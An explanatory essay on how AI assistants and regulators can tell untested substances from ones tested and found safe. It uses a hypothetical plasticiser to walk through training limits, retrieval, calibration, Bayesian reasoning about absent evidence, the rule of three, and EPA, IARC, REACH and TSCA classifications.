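# Teaching AI assistants to tell "not tested" from "tested and found safe"

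## Why "no known harm" can mean two different things

When people ask an AI assistant whether a medicine, food additive or household product is safe, the natural reply is often that there is no evidence of harm. That can be true either because toxicologists looked hard for harm and found none or because nobody looked. Toxicologists and doctors were struggling with this ambiguity long before AI assistants existed, and an assistant that learns from their writing inherits it.

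Suppose a user buys a soft plastic box for leftovers, finds the name of the lid's plasticiser on the product sheet, and asks an assistant whether that substance is safe. The user doesn't know that no one has ever run a toxicity study on it, or that toxicologists have tested two of its congeners, chemicals in the same family with the same basic structure.

The box is invented, but the situation is common. A plasticiser is an additive that manufacturers mix into a plastic, typically at percentage levels, to change its physical properties, for instance to soften it. Some of it can migrate into food. The best-known plasticisers are phthalates. *Identification and prioritisation for risk assessment of phthalates, structurally similar substances* (Lambré, Barat Baviera and colleagues, 2022), prepared for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), cites European Commission information that manufacturers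 are largely replacing five phthalates with other substances. Lambré and colleagues drew up a pool of 543 potential plasticisers and ranked 76 that the EU already authorises for contact with food. Of those 76, 59 went into the group whose latest risk assessment dates from before 2001. *Tackling the toxics in plastics packaging* reports that manufacturers use, or probably use, 4,283 chemicals in plastic packaging, and that most of these lack even the toxicity data that a hazard assessment needs.

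### Three states of knowledge

For a given substance and a given harm, there are three possibilities:

1. Hazard shown. Adequate studies have found that the substance can cause the harm.
2. Safety supported. Adequate studies have looked for the harm, at doses that matter, and have not found it.
3. Unassessed. No adequate study of the harm exists, so nobody has shown either safety or hazard.

The plasticiser in the lid has not been assessed for safety. The sentence "there is no evidence of harm" is true of it, and also of a substance whose safety good tests support. It would be false for a substance shown to be hazardous. A user will probably take the sentence as reassurance, and nothing in its wording would correct that.

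The physician R. S. Braithwaite made the same complaint about medicine, in an essay that BMJ's *Beware evidence-based evangelists* (2013) reprints in full. He called the phrase "there is no evidence to suggest" "ambiguous while seeming precise". Doctors use it both for treatments that trials have proved useless and for treatments that nobody has properly tried. One of his examples is that there is no evidence to suggest that looking both ways before crossing a street reduces pedestrian deaths. If "evidence" means a formal test in an adequately large study, the statement is correct, since no one has run the study, but it is a terrible guide to crossing a street. Braithwaite was writing about missing evidence of benefit, which careless readers take to mean that a treatment does not work. When evidence of harm is missing, they conclude that a product is safe, which is arguably a worse mistake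 to make about something that touches food every day.

Some details of the three definitions matter later. They apply to one harm at a time. A laboratory might have tested the plasticiser thoroughly for skin irritation and never for effects on reproduction, and then "tested" would be a misleading description of it. Such partial gaps are common even among chemicals whose makers have submitted hazard data to the authorities, as *Evidence for widespread human exposure to food contact chemicals* points out with the example of certain PFAS, a family of fluorinated compounds. (Regulators have their own, finer categories for incomplete data.)

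The word "adequate" is there because a study can fail to detect a harm that exists. Altman and Bland (1995) warned medical readers about this in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*. By convention, researchers call a result "not significant" when its P value, the probability of getting data at least as extreme if there were no effect, is above 5%. Readers then take "not significant" to mean "no effect", when the trial may have been too small to detect one. If the only study of the plasticiser were too small to detect a harm, the substance would still count as unassessed.

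Dose matters too, because "hazard shown" means that a substance can do harm, not that it does harm in the amounts people swallow. For example, European regulators have restricted the five phthalates after reviewing their toxicity to reproduction, yet EFSA concluded in 2019 that current exposure through food posed no identified risk. EFSA also marked its intake limits as temporary because of limitations in its own work. So a careful answer about a well-studied substance can also be complicated, but the complications come from data.

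Tests on the two congeners leave the plasticiser unassessed, whatever their results, because they are tests of other molecules. They may well justify a guess about the plasticiser, and toxicologists routinely make such guesses, but the answer should word a guess based on related compounds differently from a test of the substance itself.

### How an assistant arrives at its answer

An AI assistant runs on a language model, which developers train by having it predict the next word in huge amounts of text and adjusting it towards the right one. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), by ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, explains that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false. The model has only examples of fluent language, and it learns the regular patterns in them. Spelling is regular, so spelling mistakes disappear as models grow. OpenAI contrasts this with labelling photographs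 of pets by the animal's birthday. Birthdays follow no pattern, so an algorithm will keep getting them wrong however advanced it is.

The plasticiser's toxicity falls between spelling and birthdays: it is not wholly arbitrary, because chemical structure gives some clue to it. Whether anyone has tested the plasticiser is much closer to a birthday, because that depends on which laboratory had a grant and an interest, and the model cannot work this out from the molecule's structure.

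Even facts that appear in the training text can leave little trace if they are rare. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) explains that if a fact appears with probability *p* in the training text, the expected adjustment it makes to the model is proportional to *p*. A fact that is a thousand times rarer than another therefore produces about a thousandth of the adjustment, and later adjustments from more common material can overwrite it. Training also favours generic guesses. When asked about an obscure person born in eighteenth-century France, a model does better on average by predicting "peasant" than by trying to recall the individual. For the plasticiser, the generic continuation might be a sentence about approved food packaging with no known risks, or a warning about phthalates. In either case, the model would be applying a general statement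 about plasticisers to one that nobody has studied.

Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and, to some extent, to admit ignorance. Badhe and colleagues note that this later training can go too far and make a model hedge on obscure questions it could have answered. An assistant can make this mistake with the plasticiser too, by giving a vague "more research is needed" about a congener that has been studied extensively.

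Instead of relying on training alone, many assistants can search the web or a document collection and write their answers from the results, which engineers call retrieval. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may start a search by itself when a question would benefit from current information. For questions that need several sources, OpenAI advises developers to use a reasoning model such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which can refine its searches as it reads the results. The answers include citations.

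Searching helps a great deal when the fact is written down somewhere. For the lid, a search might return the product sheet, an official list of permitted substances, a toxicity paper on each of the two congeners and some news stories about phthalates. Every page is on topic, but none is a toxicity study of the plasticiser. *Sufficient Context* (2024) distinguishes retrieved material that contains enough to answer a question from material that does not, and reports that models often answer even when the material is insufficient. In practice, the model fills gaps in the pages with patterns from training, and the finished paragraph, with its citations, gives the user little sign of which parts came from the pages.

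### Why the gap is easy to miss

Most writing about a substance's health effects starts with a study, which reviewers and regulators cite, journalists report and encyclopedias summarize, so little is written about the effects of substances that no one has studied. Grandjean, Eriksen and colleagues (2011), in *The Matthew effect in environmental science publication*, counted journal articles by chemical and found that they cluster on a small set of substances, especially metals, that scientists had already studied heavily in the previous century. Some chemicals that the US Environmental Protection Agency had listed as research priorities had no articles in those journals at all. Grandjean and colleagues suggest that the focus on metals is partly because they are cheap to measure with equipment many laboratories already own, and because thesis advisers steer students towards methods they know.

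The amount of text about a substance is a poor guide to how much it has been tested. Sales catalogues, patents and lists of permitted ingredients can all repeat a plasticiser's name without including any toxicology. A model's training data could therefore contain the name many times but nothing about what the substance does to the liver.

People also rarely write down that they have not done a study. This matters because language models rely on attention, a mechanism that weighs each piece of the input when the model produces the next word. *AbsenceBench* (2025), a test of whether models notice what someone has removed from a document, proposes that they have difficulty because a gap gives them nothing to attend to. To probe this explanation, the researchers put a visible placeholder where a line was missing, so that the model had text to attend to. They describe their evidence as initial,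 and a line cut from a document is simpler than a study nobody ran, but the parallel is suggestive. An agency supplies a similar placeholder when it publishes a statement that it has no data on a substance, but nobody has done this for the plasticiser in the lid.

Recognising a name can lead a model to answer when it has too little information. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, that is on by default and makes the model reply that it has too little information. When a question concerns something familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known entity" signal switches that circuit off and the model answers. The signal can also fire when the model recognises a name but has no other information about it, and the model then produces a plausible but false answer. The example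 was about people, in a model that is now old, so it is only a guess that the same thing happens with chemicals. But chemical names seem well suited to causing this mistake, because even an untested phthalate has the name of a very familiar group of plasticisers in its own.

### Confidence, calibration, abstention and evidence strength

Confidence is the probability a model gives that its answer is correct. The simplest way to get it is to ask the model. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) do this in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* by having models state a number between 0 and 1. An assistant might answer that the plasticiser is harmless and give that answer a confidence of 0.8.

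A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. This can only be judged over many answers, so nobody can tell from the plasticiser alone whether 0.8 was a good number. Calibration also depends on which claim the number is attached to. An assistant could be 99% confident that "there is no evidence of harm" from the plasticiser, and be right, but this doesn't help a user who takes the sentence to mean that the plasticiser is safe.

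Abstention means declining to give a definite answer. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) treats it as a spectrum, with a plain "I don't know" at one end and partial abstention in the middle. In partial abstention, the model says it cannot answer but offers a tentative view, for instance by saying that the plasticiser itself is untested but reporting the results for its two congeners. The paper also separates reasons for abstaining that a plain "I don't know" does not distinguish. A question may be beyond what any person or model could know, or the model may be too unsure of its own answer. The plasticiser question is of the first kind, at least until someone tests it. A user told only "I don't know" might reasonably ask a toxicologist, who would not know either. "Nobody has tested this" is more useful, but it is a definite claim about the state of research, and the assistant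 could get it wrong.

Evidence strength is how much research lies behind a claim and how good that research is, as distinct from whether the claim is true. This follows the distinction in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) between direct uncertainty, about the fact itself, and indirect uncertainty, about the quality of the underlying knowledge. In a criminal trial, uncertainty about whether the accused is guilty is direct, and uncertainty about how far to trust a witness is indirect. An assistant might put 80% on the lid being harmless purely because the two congeners looked harmless in tests. It might put the same 80% on another plasticiser being harmless after several long animal studies of that very substance, one of which gave an odd result. The evidence behind the second answer is much stronger, and a user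 deciding whether to keep the box would want to know how strong the evidence behind their 80% was.

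## When finding no harm is evidence of safety

Suppose a laboratory finally tests the plasticiser in the lid for one harm, such as liver damage, and finds nothing wrong. This should reassure the owner of the box only to the extent that a clean result is more likely if the plasticiser is safe than if it is harmful. If a clean result is equally likely either way, it is no evidence of safety, however carefully the laboratory worked.

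### The rule, with numbers

This follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. In terms of odds, it reads:

odds of hazard after the finding = odds before × P(finding | hazard) / P(finding | safe)

The vertical bar means "given", and the fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. A ratio below 1 lowers the probability of hazard, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged.

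Imagine 1,000 plasticisers, of which 200 can damage the liver. Before any test, each has a 20% chance of being hazardous. A test detects 80% of the hazardous ones and gives a false alarm for 5% of the safe ones. If a laboratory tests all 1,000, then 160 of the hazardous plasticisers raise an alarm and 40 slip through. Of the 800 safe ones, 40 raise a false alarm and 760 pass. That makes 800 clean results, 40 of them wrong, so a clean test lowers the chance of hazard from 20% to 5%. (The likelihood ratio is 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, which takes the odds from 1 to 4 down to 1 to 19.)

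If nobody runs the test, no harm will be found whether the plasticiser is hazardous or safe, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The chance that it is hazardous therefore stays at 20%, four times the chance for a plasticiser that passed.

Someone who searches the literature and finds no report of harm is usually somewhere in between. Suppose laboratories have tested only 100 of the 1,000, picked at random, and journals publish every alarm but no clean results. The 100 tests produce 16 true alarms and 4 false ones. That leaves 980 plasticisers with no published alarm, of which 184 (18.8%) are hazardous. The absence of published alarms is therefore only very weak evidence of safety here.

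| What someone knows about the plasticiser | Chance of this if hazardous | Chance of this if safe | Chance of hazard afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| It passed the test | 20% | 95% | 5% |
| It passed a weaker test that detects only 20% of hazards | 80% | 95% | 17.4% |
| Nobody has published an alarm, and laboratories have tested one in ten | 92% | 99.5% | 18.8% |
| Nobody has tested it | 100% | 100% | 20% |

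An essay in the online collection Read the Sequences explains why silence has some value as evidence in a case like the third row. The starting probability is an average of the probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. In the example where the laboratory tests everything, an alarm would raise the chance of hazard to 80% and a clean result would lower it to 5%. Alarms come up a fifth of the time, so the average is 20%, which is the starting probability. So if an alarm would raise the chance of hazard, the absence of one must lower it, though perhaps only slightly.

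The philosopher Elliott Sober applied the same reasoning to fossils in 2009. If biologists look for fossils of forms intermediate between two species and find none, that is evidence against a common ancestor, because common ancestry makes it more likely that such forms once lived. But the evidence is weak, because few animals leave fossils and people find few of those. Sober also discusses a fishing net whose holes are so wide that it catches only long fish. Catching only long fish with that net is no evidence about whether the lake has short ones. Similarly, a clean result from a toxicity test that cannot detect liver damage should leave the chance of liver damage at 20%.

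Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects that this account makes absence count only when researchers strongly expected to find something, whereas geologists who study the distant past draw on missing evidence without any such expectation. He thinks they are justified because the appeal to absence gives them a framework for investigating the other assumptions their hypothesis depends on. The likelihood ratio is less demanding than the view Brewer criticizes, since the absence of a weakly expected finding still counts as weak evidence. His advice still suits toxicology quite well, where a clean result is a good reason to check whether the test could have detected the harm.

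### No events in 300 people

So far we have treated a substance as either hazardous or safe. With medicines, the question is more often how many patients will suffer a particular reaction. If 300 people take a new drug and none has the reaction, how common could it still be?

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how large a risk could be when no harm has been observed. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explained the rule to surgeons. If each patient's risk is *p*, the chance that none of *n* patients is harmed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), the largest risk that would still leave all *n* patients unharmed 5% of the time. For more than about 30 patients, this upper bound is very close to 3/*n*, so with 300 patients it is about 1%.

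Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None of the series included a reported injury to a major blood vessel that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bound on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations, depending on the size of the series.

The bound describes the worst case that fits the data, and the true risk may be far lower. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, describe a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients to make scans clearer. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. The new one has been given to 167 patients without a serious reaction. By the rule of three, its risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times that of the old agent. If the new agent were as risky as the old one,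 there would still be about a 78% chance of seeing no serious reactions in 167 patients, so their absence is very weak evidence that the new agent is safer.

Winkler and colleagues object that the rule ignores what doctors already know. They instead use the old agent's risk as their best guess for the new agent's, with a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, their upper bound is 0.11%. Much of the reassurance comes from what was already known about the old agent, and anyone quoting the figure should say so.

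The rule of three also assumes that researchers could recognize a single case of harm as caused by the drug. In any group of 300 people, some will get headaches whether or not they take the drug, so researchers who suspect it of causing headaches have to compare its users with people who didn't take it.

### Small, short and unpublished studies

In such comparisons, the detection rate in Bayes' theorem is statistical power, the probability that a study will find a significant difference if a difference of a given size exists. Altman and Bland's 1995 warning in the BMJ was mainly about low power. They cite a review of 71 trials from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that had found no significant difference between treatments. Only 30% of those trials were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference.

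Their worst example is a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. This gave them a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference they cared about was real. With the usual threshold for significance, they would also have had a 5% chance if there was no difference at all. A non-significant result was therefore about 95% likely either way, so the likelihood ratio was 1 and the result was no evidence for or against that difference. The researchers still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

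Several weak studies can be informative when combined. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks, of which only five found a significant effect. Pooling the trials showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. Counting 19 "negative" trials against five positive ones would have given the wrong answer, and the same could happen with 19 small studies that each failed to find a harm. Altman and Bland therefore advise readers to ask first whether there are any data at all, then look at the size of an association and its confidence interval. The US Environmental Protection Agency has written rules on when negative studies count.

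Repeating a test helps only if the repeats can fail for different reasons. Two independent clean results from the 80% test would lower the chance of hazard from 20% to about 1%. But if the test misses some plasticisers because rats break them down and people don't, a second rat study will miss the same ones.

A large study can also be too short. Altman and Bland thought people were too quick to dismiss several worries, including the possibility that bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, could pass to humans. Seven months later, in March 1996, the British government announced that it had. Cummings (2015), in *The Use of “No Evidence” Statements in Public Health*, traces how officials had repeated for years, accurately, that there was no evidence of transmission. But diseases of this type can incubate for decades, so there would have been no human cases by the late 1980s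 even if people could catch BSE. Cummings contrasts this with scrapie, a related disease of sheep. Researchers concluded in 1987 that scrapie does not pass to humans after running a 15-year study of the corresponding human disease in France and reviewing the world literature.

For drugs meant for long-term use, ICH, an international body that harmonises the rules for testing medicines, accepts 100 patients treated for at least a year as part of the safety data. If none of them has a serious adverse event, ICH considers this reasonable assurance that no more than 3% of patients would have one within a year. This is the rule of three with *n* = 100, and it covers only the first year.

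Unpublished results weaken both silence and published clean results as evidence of safety. If journals or companies hold back half of the alarms in the earlier example, silence lowers the chance of hazard only to 19.4%, and if they hold back all of them it stays at 20%. Now suppose a company runs the 80% test three times and releases one clean result. A reader who assumes there was only one test will put the chance of hazard at 5%. But a hazardous plasticiser has a 49% chance of passing at least one of three tests, which raises the figure to about 11%.

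### Do people judge these arguments sensibly?

Logicians call the step from "nobody has shown that this is harmful" to "this is not harmful" an argument from ignorance, and textbooks have long listed it as a fallacy. The stock example is that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. Oaksford and Hahn (2004) argued in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* that such examples are weak because of their content, and that other arguments of the same form are good. Hahn and Oaksford (2006) explain in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* that the ghost argument fails because we doubt that our tests could detect a ghost and because we thought ghosts unlikely to begin with. The argument "This drug is not toxic, because no toxic effects were observed" can be strong if the tests were sensitive.

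In their 2004 experiment, Oaksford and Hahn asked people to judge short dialogues, some of them about whether a drug had side effects. They varied whether the speaker cited one study or 50, whether the evidence was positive or negative, and how strongly the listener already believed the conclusion. People found 50 studies more convincing than one, and positive evidence more convincing than negative. Both reactions make sense. If hazard and safety are equally likely before the liver test, an alarm makes hazard 94% likely, while a clean result makes safety only 83% likely, because the test misses hazards more often than it raises false alarms.

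Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, repeated the experiment with other topics, such as privatising public transport. Seventy-three students and staff at Cardiff University rated how convinced a listener should be, from 0 to 10. Positive arguments averaged 4.53, only slightly higher than negative ones at 4.27. The reliability of the source mattered far more. Arguments from good sources averaged 5.58, while arguments from poor ones, such as street interviews on television, averaged 3.21.

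A second experiment, with 72 students, was closer to the problem of searching for something and not finding it. Suppose a colleague hasn't said he will miss the staff picnic. If everyone has replied to the invitation, he is coming, but if nobody has replied yet, his silence isn't evidence either way. Hahn and colleagues call this property of a source epistemic closure, which is much the same as source coverage, and treat it as a matter of degree. Across four topics, arguments like the picnic one averaged 3.36 out of 10. The average was 6.16 for arguments that a book must be on the shelf because the library's electronic catalogue didn't show otherwise. People seem to trust a catalogue to record missing books.

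Cummings tested how 879 adults aged 18 to 65 judge "no evidence" claims about health. They read eight passages, each ending in such a claim, and decided whether the reassuring conclusion followed. The passages varied in whether enough research existed and whether someone had reviewed all of it. In one, several thousand people had taken a new asthma drug in trials on two continents, and an expert committee had reviewed all the results and found no evidence that the drug was unsafe. When there was enough research and all of it had been reviewed, 68.4% accepted the conclusion. The share was 33% when there was enough research but the review was limited, 16.6% when all the research had been reviewed but there wasn't enough of it, and 10.3% when neither condition was met.

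The passages also differed in subject, which probably affected the answers. Only 17.6% accepted the conclusion about genetically modified food, about half the average for its category. But the four figures fall in the order the Bayesian account predicts. The plasticiser is most like the third case, in which someone searches thoroughly but the research doesn't exist or has barely begun. About five people in six were unpersuaded by that case. They could judge it because the passages described the research. An assistant that tells a user only "there is no evidence of harm" leaves out the information that Cummings's participants relied on.

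An omission can even be a bad sign. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, gave 95 students an application to study mathematics at university, followed by a reference. When the applicant's mathematics teacher wrote only that he was punctual and tried to look smart, the students' opinion of him fell. The same words from a tutor who barely knew him had no reliable effect. The teacher would have known how good the applicant was at mathematics, and would have mentioned it if he were good.

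A manufacturer that publishes clean results and withholds alarms is in the same position as the teacher. If it tests one plasticiser in ten, the lack of a published result for a plasticiser raises the chance that it is hazardous from 20% to 21.3%. If it tests all of them, a missing result means that the test raised an alarm, and the chance of hazard is 80%. So an assistant can't interpret a gap in the literature without some idea of who would have run the tests and published the results.

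### Probability and the weight of evidence

Each calculation above gives a single probability, which doesn't show how strong the evidence behind it is. Suppose nobody has tested any member of one family of chemicals, and a toxicologist considers every possible share of harmful members, from none to all, equally likely. In a second family, laboratories have tested 98 members and found exactly half of them harmful. The next untested member of either family has a 50% chance of being harmful.

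Statisticians can describe both states with a beta distribution, which gives the probability of each possible value of a share. Beta(*a*, *b*) has a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*). The toxicologist's view is Beta(1, 1) for the first family and, after the 98 tests, Beta(50, 50) for the second. Both have a mean of 0.5, but the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 0.29 for the first and 0.05 for the second. New results therefore change the first estimate much more. If ten more members of each family pass a perfectly accurate test, the estimate for the first family drops from 50% to 8%, and the estimate for the second drops only to 45%.

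The economist John Maynard Keynes made this distinction in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). He called the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability its "weight", and pointed out that new evidence always adds weight, even if the probability stays the same. Standard deviation is only a rough measure of weight, since a surprising result adds weight but can also widen the spread. Keynes was unsure how much this weight mattered in practice.

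There is a serious argument that the difference between the two families of chemicals doesn't matter. Someone deciding tonight whether to eat from a box made with one of these chemicals faces a 50% chance of harm whichever family the chemical comes from. The expected damage is the same, so the decision should be too.

Winkler and colleagues agree that a single number is enough for some decisions. They became interested in the subject when Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, became the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. To work out the chance that she was ill, they needed the test's false-positive rate. The right figure to use was the mean of their distribution for that rate, which gave a chance of about 5%. The rule of three's upper bound sounds more cautious, but it would have given about 2% and made illness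 look less likely.

But Winkler and colleagues add that deciding whether to run more trials requires the whole distribution. Suppose a manufacturer will use a chemical family only if its estimated share of harmful members is below 40%. The estimate for both families is 50%, so it rejects both for now. Ten more tests of the well-studied family can't change that decision, because even ten clean results would lower the estimate only to 45%. Ten tests of the unstudied family have a 36% chance of bringing its estimate below 40%, so only that family is worth paying to test.

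## How regulators classify substances that lack adequate tests

The manufacturer in the last example can wait for ten more tests. A regulator often has to decide what people may breathe, drink or buy before any tests exist, and one way to cope is to leave the untested substances out of the calculation. In the National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2009), a committee advising the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found the agency doing this. With few exceptions, EPA's programmes for air, drinking water and hazardous-waste sites treated insufficiently studied substances as though they posed no risk worth regulating. (One exception was dioxin-like compounds, which toxicologists judge by their tested relatives.)

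### Missing defaults

A default is an assumption that a regulator makes when it lacks data on a substance. For example, when a chemical causes cancer in animals and nobody has studied it in people, EPA assumes that it could cause cancer in people too. EPA publishes this assumption, so anyone can argue with it. A missing default is an assumption that also fills a gap in the data, but that nobody has stated. The National Academies' *Strategies for Improving Risk Assessment* introduced the term in 1994.

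A missing default can enter a risk assessment when risks are added together. Suppose a waste site contains ten chemicals. EPA has cancer estimates for four of them, which add up to a lifetime risk of 8 in a million. It has no estimates for the other six because it has no adequate studies of them, so they add nothing to the total. The total is the same as if good studies had shown all six to be harmless, even though the people involved may not believe they are.

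The 2009 committee compared this to how statistical analysts often treat two variables as independent when they know nothing about the relationship between them. That may be reasonable, but it sets the correlation at exactly 0, when it could be anything from −1 to 1.

Counting an untested risk as zero also distorts choices between chemicals. If a manufacturer replaces a plasticiser that has a small, well-measured cancer risk with one that nobody has tested, the estimated cancer risk falls to zero. The committee warned that nobody can meaningfully compare the risks of such a swap. Manufacturers who replace the five restricted phthalates with less-studied plasticisers create the same problem.

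The committee wanted EPA to replace the hidden zero with an explicit default. EPA would first assume that an untested chemical's potency falls within the same range as the potencies of tested chemicals. That gives a spread of possible potencies, including a probability, estimated from data, that the chemical has no effect. EPA would then narrow the spread using the chemical's structure, then short-term laboratory tests, then data on any closely related, well-studied chemicals. The 20% starting chance of hazard in the previous section is a crude version of the first step.

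The committee acknowledged that this proposal's default will overstate the risk if laboratories mostly run long cancer tests on chemicals they already suspect, because the tested chemicals will then be more toxic on average than the untested ones. It also thought there were enough data to begin with cancer and a few other harms, but not with many of the most worrying ones, such as damage to reproduction, the immune system or the developing brain. It expected the full system to take 10 to 20 years.

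EPA has since made some of its other assumptions easier to find. In November 2025, it published the default values it uses when a company supplies no data on, for example, how much of a new chemical stays in the equipment before cleaning (EPA, 2025). These defaults concern how much of a chemical escapes or reaches workers, and don't include the default for unknown toxicity that the committee asked for.

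### Cancer categories

EPA's 2005 cancer guidelines separate chemicals with too little data to assess from those judged unlikely to cause cancer. EPA's *Risk Assessment Carcinogenic Effects* lists the categories as "carcinogenic to humans", "likely", "suggestive evidence", "inadequate information to assess carcinogenic potential" and "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans". In a draft, EPA (2003) reserved "not likely" for data robust enough to show no basis for concern, and "inadequate information" for data too poor to support an assessment. For cancer, these are close to what we have called "safety supported" and "unassessed". The guidelines also recommend judging swallowing and inhaling separately, since a chemical might be well studied by only one route.

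EPA can use negative studies to classify a substance as "not likely" to cause cancer only if well-conducted cancer studies in at least two appropriate animal species find no cancer, no other evidence suggests that the substance causes it, and no human data contradict the animal results. Finding no cancer in a group of exposed people is generally not enough by itself.

Trusting rats and mice over people makes sense here because animal studies often have a better detection rate. A laboratory can choose a high dose and follow the animals for most of their lives, while many studies of people involve low or uncertain doses and last only a fraction of a lifetime. Requiring two species also helps because a second rat study may miss whatever the first one missed.

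EPA's "inadequate information" label did not prevent the missing default, however. The National Research Council committee pointed out that EPA doesn't calculate a cancer risk for a chemical with this label, so the chemical counts as zero in the totals. An assistant could make the same mistake by noting that nobody has tested the plasticiser, then leaving that out when it sums up the risks of the lid.

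The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, has a similar scheme that ranks the strength of the evidence that something causes cancer, not the size of the risk. IARC (2019) puts whatever fits no other group into Group 3, "not classifiable as to its carcinogenicity to humans". IARC warns that this "is not a determination of non-carcinogenicity or overall safety" and often means large gaps in research.

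IARC used to have a Group 4, "probably not carcinogenic to humans". A copy of IARC's list on the compliance website Certifico shows 501 agents in Group 3 and only one in Group 4. *An approximated one-quarter of IARC Group 3 (unclassifiable) chemicals* (2019) argues that about a quarter of the Group 3 chemicals belonged in Group 4. CAREX Canada, a project that tracks exposure to carcinogens, reports that IARC instead abolished Group 4 when it updated its rules.

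| State of knowledge about cancer | EPA | IARC |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard shown or probable | Carcinogenic, or likely to be | Group 1 or 2A |
| Some evidence of hazard | Suggestive evidence | Group 2B |
| Unassessed | Inadequate information | Group 3 |
| Safety supported | Not likely to be carcinogenic | Group 3, sometimes with an added sentence |

IARC's experts may add a sentence to a Group 3 classification describing the agent as well studied and without evidence of carcinogenic activity, but they don't have to. Someone who sees only "Group 3" therefore can't tell whether a chemical passed good tests or never had any. The phrase "no evidence of harm" has the same problem.

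The evidence ratings used to assign the group number are more informative than the number itself. For studies in people, IARC distinguishes "inadequate evidence" from "evidence suggesting lack of carcinogenicity". The second requires several high-quality studies that cover the full range of doses people are known to encounter, with consistent results and narrow confidence intervals. Even then, the conclusion applies only to the cancers, people, doses and length of follow-up studied, and IARC adds that nobody can ever rule out a very small risk.

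"Inadequate evidence" can mean that there are no human data, only poor data, or good studies that disagree. When IARC rates laboratory work on how a chemical acts in the body, it counts both negative and missing results as "inadequate". An assistant that quotes a regulator's label should check which of these situations applies, because a user would probably want to know if good studies had disagreed.

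### What the law does about a data gap

The EU's main chemicals law, REACH, has an article titled "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year has to register it, with data, before selling it. The bigger the tonnage, the more data the company must provide. Small volumes require tests for effects such as skin irritation and mutations in bacteria, while a 90-day animal study normally becomes necessary only at 100 tonnes. Companies can fill some gaps by read-across, which means using data from similar substances. A registered substance may therefore not have been assessed for cancer risk, so an assistant shouldn't treat registration as proof of testing.

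The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 originally required EPA to assume that chemicals already on sale were safe until someone showed that they were harmful. Rayasam, Koman and colleagues (2022), in *Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) Implementation*, report that EPA regulated fewer than 10 of more than 86,000 such chemicals in the law's first 40 years.

EPA could issue an order restricting a new chemical only if information about it was insufficient *and* the chemical either might pose an unreasonable risk or would reach people or the environment in large amounts. Almost 90% of notices for new chemicals went through without any restriction.

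The 2016 amendment changed that "and" to "or". Under the current text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, EPA must prohibit or limit a new chemical on the basis of insufficient information alone, as far as necessary to protect against unreasonable risk. EPA must also make a finding on each new chemical before a company can manufacture it. If EPA misses its deadline, it normally refunds the company's fee, but it must still make the finding.

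This is weaker than "no data, no market". An order can let a company start manufacturing under restrictions while laboratories run the missing tests. The company has to hand over health data that it has or can reasonably obtain, but it doesn't have to run a basic set of tests first. EPA's *Regulatory Determinations made under Section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* also lists exemptions, including one for many chemicals made in quantities of up to 10,000 kilograms a year. For chemicals already on the market, Rayasam and colleagues note that EPA, rather than the manufacturer, still has to obtain the data. (The act excludes food additives, so a plasticiser that migrates into leftovers would generally come under food law instead.)

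In August 2026, CHIPS Communities United and the Sierra Club sued EPA over two new chemicals for making semiconductors. The plaintiffs' lawyers say in Earthjustice's *Groups Sue EPA Over Approval of Toxic Semiconductor Chemicals* that EPA approved both for immediate use after identifying possible risks, including cancer and sudden death, while admitting that it lacked the information to calculate those risks. Perkins (2026) reports in the Guardian that one of these lawyers says EPA doesn't know at what level the chemicals are acutely lethal.

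*NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals* (Bergeson, 2026) explains that, under EPA's orders, the companies must stop manufacturing after set time limits unless EPA has received certain test results. EPA therefore stated what it didn't know and made continued manufacturing depend on tests to find out. The plaintiffs object to what workers and neighbours may be exposed to in the meantime.

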